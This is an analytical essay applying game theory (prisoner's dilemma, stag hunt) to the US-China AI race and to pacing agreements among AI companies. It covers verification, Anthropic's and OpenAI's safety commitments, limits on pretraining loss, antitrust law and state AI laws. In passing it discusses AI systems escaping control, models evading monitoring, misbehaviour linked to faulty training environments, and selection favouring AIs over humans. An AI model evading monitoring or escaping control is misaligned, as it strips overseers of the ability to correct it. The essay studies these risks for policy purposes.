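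One way to test whether the gain comes only from rank is to suppose that everyone makes the same extra effort. If the heater firms would still launch in the same order, a limit on effort would not hurt them as a group, but if the extra effort would also produce better heaters, a limit would hurt customers.

An agreement among everyone now involved to end an outcome is not enough if the outcome would later return. Suppose every manager in an industry promised to run safety tests and kept the promise. Careless firms might still dominate again in ten years because they have lower costs. In that case, the remedy has to change which firms survive, for example through a safety label that makes customers willing to pay more.

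How far a remedy must reach depends on who could enter the competition. If a new heater factory takes years to build, the existing firms and their regulator can see it coming. If anybody can import heaters and sell them online, a rule that binds only domestic manufacturers will fail, and the regulator has to control sales instead. A global authority is worth considering only if dangerous newcomers could appear anywhere and could harm people who had never dealt with them.

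Each remedy may change the kind of problem people face, so somebody has to diagnose it again. For example, a fine too small to solve a prisoner's dilemma may turn it into a stag hunt.

Even correct answers leave out the dispute over terms that Fearon describes. Two sides may both want a limit but go years without one because each is holding out for better terms. Better inspections will not end such a stalemate, but a threat to exclude one side from the deal may. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to create their own free trade area. In Fearon's terms, a state that might miss the deal has less reason to hold out.

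### What a wrong diagnosis costs

| The real problem | People take it for | They try | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pledges and inspection reports | Honest firms pay for tests while the others save the money |
| Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Heavy fines | Firms pay for an enforcement agency they do not need, and lose time arguing over who will control it |
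| Contest for rank | Stag hunt | Publishing what each firm spends | Each firm learns how much it must spend to get ahead |
| Useful competition | Contest for rank | A cap on effort | Customers lose better products |
| Selection pressure | Lack of agreement among present firms | A voluntary pact | Firms that keep the pact lose sales to newcomers |
| Conflict of values | Coordination failure | Negotiation | The rival uses the time to grow |
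| Any problem that a local rule could solve | A universal trap | A single dominant actor | Everybody risks a tyranny that no outsider can end |

The evidence is strongest for the first of these mistakes. In slides for a talk, Barrett (2016) argued that climate negotiators had repeatedly treated their problem as a prisoner's dilemma and then relied on voluntary contributions, which are a poor remedy for one. He and Dannenberg tested a procedure like the one used in climate talks, in which players set a target, made pledges and reviewed them. The review raised targets and pledges but not contributions, so such a process can look like progress for years. Barrett thinks the international system is bad at enforcement and good at coordination, so negotiators should look for agreements that need only coordination.

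Small groups make the same mistake when they agree on a plan without penalties to enforce it. *Learning from regulatory failure*, a 2024 study of a commons experiment, found that 96 per cent of groups agreed on a plan to conserve the shared resource, but only about a third set up penalties. Groups with penalties had a median score of 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the others. The groups chose whether to have penalties, so the more cooperative ones may have been more likely to adopt them.

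Some of these mistakes cost more than others, and the difference can settle what to do when the diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose a regulator thinks an industry is 70 per cent likely to be in a stag hunt and 30 per cent likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection reports cost 1 and work only in the stag hunt, while full enforcement costs 5 and works in both. If the regulator tries the reports first and adds enforcement only if they fail, the expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, half the cost of starting with enforcement. But careless firms do damage during a failed attempt, and the regulator should start with enforcement if that damage would exceed about 8.3. A faulty heater may do less damage than that before the regulator steps in, but a rival who can win everything with one move may do far more.

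## The AI race between states

Governments competing to build advanced AI fear that a rival could win everything with one move. People often call the competition between the United States and China an arms race, but it could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Several models address this question, and in nearly all of them the answer depends on how much a government thinks it would lose in a disaster compared with what it would gain by coming first.

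### When racing pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other, which can only adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating means neglecting safety, so if either country does it, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. In the usual notation:

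R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Greed, T − R, is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Fear, P − S, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The shared cost c reduces greed but does not change fear, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears that cost whether or not it accelerates too.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then (0.5 − x)(A − B) equals 16, and the type of game depends on whether c is above or below 16.

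| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerates, the other does not (T) | 66 | 46 |
| Neither accelerates (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 30 |
| One holds back alone (S) | 34 | 14 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

When the cost c is just above 16, restraint is possible but not likely. By the belief threshold for stag hunts, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 16/c. This threshold is 80 per cent when c is 20, 53 per cent when c is 30 and 10 per cent when c is 160. Governments that consider racing only slightly too dangerous would need to be almost certain of each other's restraint.

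Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from their AI in the meantime. Commercial success before AGI makes a race harder to stop. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so that nine rounds pass without it on average, and a country that commits to accelerating earns 1 more per round from better products. That country gains an extra 9 before AGI arrives, so c has to exceed 25 instead of 16 to make restraint worthwhile.

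Retaliation works in the other direction. Suppose c is only 10, each country earns 5 a round if both hold back and 4 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If one accelerates, the other does too in every later round. The first gets a better chance of winning only if AGI arrives before the other responds. Each country does better to hold back if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 70 per cent. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI is close.

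### How likely disaster has to be

The danger can also go into the model as a probability. Suppose that if neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. A country that builds it alone keeps control of it with probability 1 − d and gets W, while the other gets L. With probability d it loses control, and both get D, a disaster. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, a lone builder can expect (1 − d)W − d|D|, which is less than 0 when

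d > W/(W + |D|)

If a government considers disaster as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause can hold only if the risk of disaster exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. People who say that a pause is possible only if disaster is more likely than not are assuming that a government would value victory as much as it would dread extinction.

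L does not appear in the formula, so a fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how confident each government must be that the other will pause before it should pause too. Suppose W is 1, D is −9 and d is 20 per cent. If losing to the other country counts as −1, a government should pause when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is as bad as disaster, this threshold rises to 80 per cent. If losing is mild, say −0.5, and the risk of disaster is below about 3 per cent, both governments prefer the race to a mutual pause, and the game is a deadlock.

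This version assumes that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, so the loser's project no longer matters. If the loser's system could also escape control, two projects would be more dangerous than one. With L at −1 and independent risks, a country would then do better to stop once d exceeded 11 per cent, even if the other carried on. A country that believed d was above that threshold would have reason to stop without a treaty or inspectors.

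Nobody has a reliable estimate of d, and W depends on who is deciding. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing within his lifetime may accept a risk that his citizens would refuse.

### Survival, war and sabotage

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing defeats itself. Supporters of an American race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country. States that mainly want to survive should therefore prefer that nobody races. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma,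 another name for a stag hunt.

Such a state may still race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. It builds because that seems less risky. If it became convinced that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, it would hold back, even if its opinion of the technology stayed the same.

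The argument is strongest for governments that race only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim would gain something by winning, and China has reason to suspect that the United States has it.

Fearon doubts that the prize is so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists, he argues that AGI will not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the rival can use decoys, disperse its weapons or disconnect them from networks, and nobody can rehearse the attack. In the RAND model, this raises B, the value of coming second. If B is 70 instead of 20, accelerating gains only 6 before the shared cost, and a c of 10 is enough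 to make the race a stag hunt. But governments act on how large they believe the prize is. Karl Mueller, another contributor, advises a country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival, and admits that companies looking for investors have every reason to oversell it.

The option of sabotage makes cooperation harder. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models a single encounter in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does. "Wonder weapons", repeated encounters and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each increase the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. Abraham and colleagues reach a different result on repetition,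 possibly because a country in their model can always retaliate by speeding up, which it may be unable to do after successful sabotage.

### When governments disagree about the risk

Most of these calculations assume that both governments see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model, and it may be the most important one. Suppose that the United States puts the shared cost at 10 and China puts it at 30, with the other numbers unchanged. China would hold back if the United States did, but the United States would accelerate whatever China did. An inspector would truthfully report this to China, and China would accelerate too.

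Verification alone therefore fails, but it would help if American incentives changed first. A penalty above 6 would cancel American greed. A penalty of 10 would put the United States in a stag hunt, where it would hold back if it thought China was more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors could then provide that confidence. Nobody can fine the United States, but evidence can have the same effect. If American officials came to believe that c was 30, they would face the same stag hunt as China.

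A rival government's warnings about AI are poor evidence of danger. A government that wants to win the race gains if its rival slows down, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger, just as Aumann's stag hunter has a motive to promise cooperation. A test that American researchers could repeat on their own models would be more convincing than a speech by a Chinese leader, and the same is true for Chinese researchers and a speech by an American leader.

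### Leaders and laggards

In the RAND model, two countries that both accelerate have the same chance of winning as before, and both bear c. In that respect they are like the heater firms that skipped their tests and still launched in the same order. If the countries start level, a limit on pace would spare them c without changing their rank.

Suppose instead that one country has a 70 per cent chance of being first when both choose the same pace. With c at 10, the countries can expect:

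| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | 66 | 34 |
| Limit that preserves the lead | 76 | 44 |
| Equal ceilings that remove the lead | 60 | 60 |

Both states prefer a limit that preserves the lead to an open race, but the leader prefers an open race to equal ceilings. A more serious difficulty is that the two may disagree about who is winning. If the laggard expects to draw level in an open race, it values the race at 50 and rejects a limit that preserves the lead, which is worth only 44 to it. A compromise that left the leader with a 60 per cent chance would still suit both states, but if the shared danger, c, were only 5, no compromise would suit both. Rivals who are both optimistic about the race need a bigger shared danger to agree on a limit.

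American policy resembles the leader's in the table. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Unlike a cap, export controls bind only one contestant. They might make a laggard readier to settle if it believed they would keep it behind. Bessent reported that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Chinese planners may disagree, in which case the controls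 give them no reason to accept a lower rank.

The two countries may also want different things. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy once someone has developed it. A treaty that limited only the most advanced models would then set back the United States far more than China. A government can propose such a limit because it fears the technology or because it is behind, and other governments can't tell which from the proposal alone.

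### Whether knowing more is safer

Inspection gives each side information about the other, which is not always good. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competing AI teams and finds that knowing more about rivals' progress can raise the danger.

A variation on the RAND numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 16, before subtracting the shared cost c, if the race is close, and 4 if it is lopsided, since extra effort then hardly changes who wins. Each government thinks the two cases equally likely, so it values accelerating at 10. If c is 12, both hold back as long as they trust each other. If their spies then report that the race is close, accelerating is worth 16 and both race. But if c is 8, the governments race without intelligence, and with good intelligence they hold back whenever the race is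 lopsided. Information about progress can therefore raise or lower the danger, depending on how high the governments think the shared cost is.

The volume by Kreps and colleagues also contains disagreement. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors already neglect safety to keep up. Mueller points out that openness about technology may calm a rival but will also make that rival more capable. He compares a country facing a decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because it considered the alternative worse.

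If two governments have agreed on a limit, each needs to know whether the other is keeping to it, and an inspector can answer that with yes or no. Governments may start racing if they also learn how good the other side's latest model is or how soon it may reach AGI, because this shows which side is ahead. A treaty would therefore do well to keep information about compliance separate from information about rank.

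### What inspectors could check

Any superintelligence project would need specialised chips, large data centres, electricity and researchers. Katzke and Futerman think rivals could watch all of these, and doubt that a country could keep such a project secret. Inspectors would find it harder to check what the equipment is doing than to check the equipment itself.

| Object | What outsiders can observe | What they may miss | What close inspection would expose |
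|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories and recorded sales | Smuggled chips, or chips rented abroad | Where a country keeps its computing power |
| Data centres | Buildings and power supply | What the chips are computing | Weak points for sabotage |
| Training runs | Very little | Runs divided among several sites | Methods and data |
| Finished models | Versions on public sale | Unreleased models | The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |

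Anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the model itself, whereas inspecting a missile base does not give the inspector the missiles. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described is therefore sharper for AI than for missiles. Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes that China cannot accept any agreement that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

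Inspectors could avoid this problem by counting chips and measuring electricity instead of examining models. A limit on the computing power used in one training run would require less access, but it would weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a run at the limit could after three years achieve what had once required eight times as much. Shorter runs would also be harder to catch. Inspectors with a 40 per cent chance of noticing an illegal run each month would notice 87 per cent of four-month runs but only 64 per cent of two-month runs.

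Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. Vaynman and Volpe take almost the opposite view. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and both are spread throughout the economy. A state can disguise military work as commercial work, and inspectors who tried to tell them apart would learn military and industrial secrets.

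The disagreement arises partly because the papers are about different things. Vaynman and Volpe write about AI in weapons, such as software that can direct delivery vehicles or a swarm of drones, while Katzke and Futerman write about one enormous project to build superintelligence. But if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving the models they sell, there will be no separate project to look for. An agreement would then have to limit commercial development too, and governments would give up much more by signing it.

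### Proposed agreements

Of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* would ask the most of the two countries, with a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman would also prohibit superintelligence projects, but would let countries go on competing in other kinds of AI. Countries would then keep most of the commercial returns and have less reason to cheat, provided inspectors could distinguish superintelligence projects from other AI work.

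Others propose an international consortium. According to Abraham and colleagues' summary of these plans, it would be modelled on Cold War arms control, give members real-time access to the most advanced AI models and penalise defectors. The access would be hardest to obtain, for the reason Chatham House gives, and the penalties would have to deter even the largest members.

Vaynman and Volpe want to restore the difference between military and civilian AI instead. They propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree that military systems must use distinctive hardware, watermarks that others can verify, or special safety procedures. Companies would join to win government contracts, keep access to profitable markets and get help with compliance costs. The markers would make restraint easier to observe, but a state could still build unmarked weapons, so members would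 need a way to find them. The cartel would also do little to stop a race towards superintelligence, since the most dangerous system might be civilian.

A country can also make itself more resilient without other countries' consent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) puts resilience first and does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It proposes protecting the American AI industry from attack and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. In the RAND model, resilience makes coming second less bad, which raises B. If B rises from 20 to 50, mutual restraint can hold when c, the cost of a disaster, is above 10 instead of 16. But resilience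 may also make a disaster look less costly. If it lowered c from 14 to 8 at the same time, both countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have been talking, though not about limits. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This gives Chinese officials, who can read the same report, a reason to say little.

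In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Bessent, the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

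Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general appeal by Xi to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

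None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI, but they may still help. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company, a quick message from Beijing could keep Washington from treating it as an attack. The channel would work best when both sides wanted to avoid a misunderstanding, and worst when the country at fault wanted to hide what had happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

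The promise about military decisions is harder to judge because its scope is vague. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a war, so a promise confined to that may need little enforcement. But in air defence or a battle between drones, a side that waits a few seconds for a human to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Both sides would be tempted to break a promise covering those decisions, and inspectors could not easily tell afterwards whether a human had really decided.

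Exchanging test methods may be the most useful part, because it could change what each government believes about c, but only if the results were alarming and both sides believed them.

Chatham House expects little more for now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wishes. It thinks a lasting agreement may come only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. A crisis could raise both governments' estimates of the danger at once, which diplomacy has not done. But if they disagreed about who had caused it, each might fear the other more and race harder. Waiting for a disaster also assumes that the first one will be small enough to learn from.

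## AI companies and the selection of AI systems

Competition among AI companies in one country should be easier to restrain than the race between the United States and China, because a government can fine companies on its own territory but nobody can fine either state. So far, though, the companies have mostly relied on promises about their own conduct, which they can rewrite.

### Promises that depend on rivals

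Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

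Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in 2025 for reasons unrelated to rivals. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, because the promise added unnecessary complexity. In May it stopped requiring one security standard to protect models against sophisticated insiders, because it thought models under that standard did not need this protection.

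The revision of February 2026 went much further. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive had told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because, if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

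Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
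|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

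The second promise is the kind a cautious player in a stag hunt would make. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all its competitors. If there are four and each is independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 66 per cent. None of the promises to delay covers the case where a careful company has one careless rival close behind, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not promise to.

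Anthropic still promises to maintain the safeguards that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review any report that covers highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The board must approve any report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. In effect, Anthropic has replaced a promise to stop with promises to disclose. Disclosure can reassure rivals that want to be careful, but it will not prevent a company from racing if it prefers to.

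In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments by any company worthless. The second conclusion is too strong, since the existing safeguards survived. But Anthropic rewrote its most burdensome promise before having to keep it, and was evidently willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

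OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also spoken in favour of slowing down. In September 2026, three days after it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They named no outside body that had checked this. A pause can reassure rivals only if they can see it, and if they first learned of this one from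 the essay, they were two months too late to respond by pausing too.

### Pausing together

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that this would be hard because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. It added that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

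The offer to pause fits a stag hunt, while the remark about quiet defection fits a prisoner's dilemma. Both may be accurate if Anthropic would keep an agreement but expects others to cheat. Or perhaps every company would like to cheat and would refrain only because the others would notice and resume. In that case, as in Fearon's model of treaties, the agreement would hold only if the others noticed cheating quickly enough.

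In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories. Like a rival government's warnings about AI, their signatures are weak evidence of what the companies themselves would do. Much money is also at stake, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

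### What a common limit would measure

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code. At a loss of 0.99, roughly the level of GPT-3.5, a model gives the correct next fragment a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, it is about 47 per cent.

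Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone. They may have little time to negotiate this limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a company almost three years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one.

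Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three problems with a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The first problem is that loss does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

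The second problem is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, as navies put theirs into cruisers after 1922. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous kind of training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also pointed out that a company waiting at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

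The companies' loss figures are not comparable. Each company measures loss on its own code, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If one company splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their losses per fragment are 0.76 and 0.58, so the second model looks much better. An outside body could make the figures comparable by measuring each model's loss per character on the same secret text, but the limit would still not cover gains from reinforcement learning.

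Kaplan would therefore also track the ability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts this spending from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. The company can earn money from the computers it frees, so it loses less by holding back. Dean and Larsen concede that company logs alone would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. This limit, like one on the size of training runs, would weaken as methods improved.

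Outside inspectors have already run into the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. Rivals who read the report therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since set out a plan for closer inspection, in which evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors.

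### When a joint pause may be illegal

American companies that agreed to pause AI development together might break the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

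The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Each company can lawfully decide to pause alone, even under public pressure, but Felstead agrees with Anthropic that this would achieve little. A formal agreement between companies carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

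Safety may be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding among its members because it thought price competition endangered the public. Felstead accepts that judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but the companies could face years of litigation, and plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

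This legal risk can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it races while the other pauses, 2 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. If companies that pause by agreement each expect to lose 1.5 in legal costs, and a company that pauses alone has no legal costs, mutual restraint is worth only 2.5. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so an inspector who assured each that the other was pausing would no longer be enough.

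Felstead thinks the antitrust ban exists for good reason and wants only a narrow exception. American authorities could explain which safety agreements they would tolerate, and they have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. A law that required developers to stop at a certain level of capability would work better, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary pause.

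### What the laws check

American law already does something about information, but much less about pace. The table's entries on state laws are based on summaries by the news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster, and those on the three federal proposals are based on the newsletter Transformer. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | What it would reveal | What it would limit |
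|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 15 days | Nothing about pace |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Nothing about pace |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Results of yearly independent audits, from 2028 | Nothing about pace |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Results of evaluations | Models that the government finds dangerous |
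| MONITOR Act (federal) | Results of evaluations | Release of advanced models without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | What government evaluators see inside companies | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the growth of capabilities |

GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the California and New York laws. California's SB 53 makes a company liable if it breaks its own framework, so its commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. But a company can still commit to little, and it can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

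The penalties are small. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, less than one day's revenue for the smallest of them. A fine of that size may persuade a company to file a report, but it would not stop one that expected to gain billions by launching first. These laws mainly provide verification, so they suit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported several such state laws but that transparency was no longer sufficient.

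The federal proposals could reduce the benefit of defecting, because a company that cannot release a model without approval gains less from skipping its tests. A cap on the growth of capabilities would bind all American companies at once, so none would have to trust the others or fear an antitrust suit. But legislators would have to define what they were capping, and the dispute about pretraining loss shows how hard that is. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If pretraining loss kept falling at its recent pace, it would drop by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the models that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

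AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear within a country or internationally. A limit that applied only in the US would end the race between American companies, but they would lose some of their lead over China because the limit would not bind Chinese companies.

### Selection among AI systems

Rules like these affect companies' choices, but competition may also change which AI systems survive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the usual conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, and later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy, adapt and imitate what worked. Systems that earn more money or attract more users have more successors.

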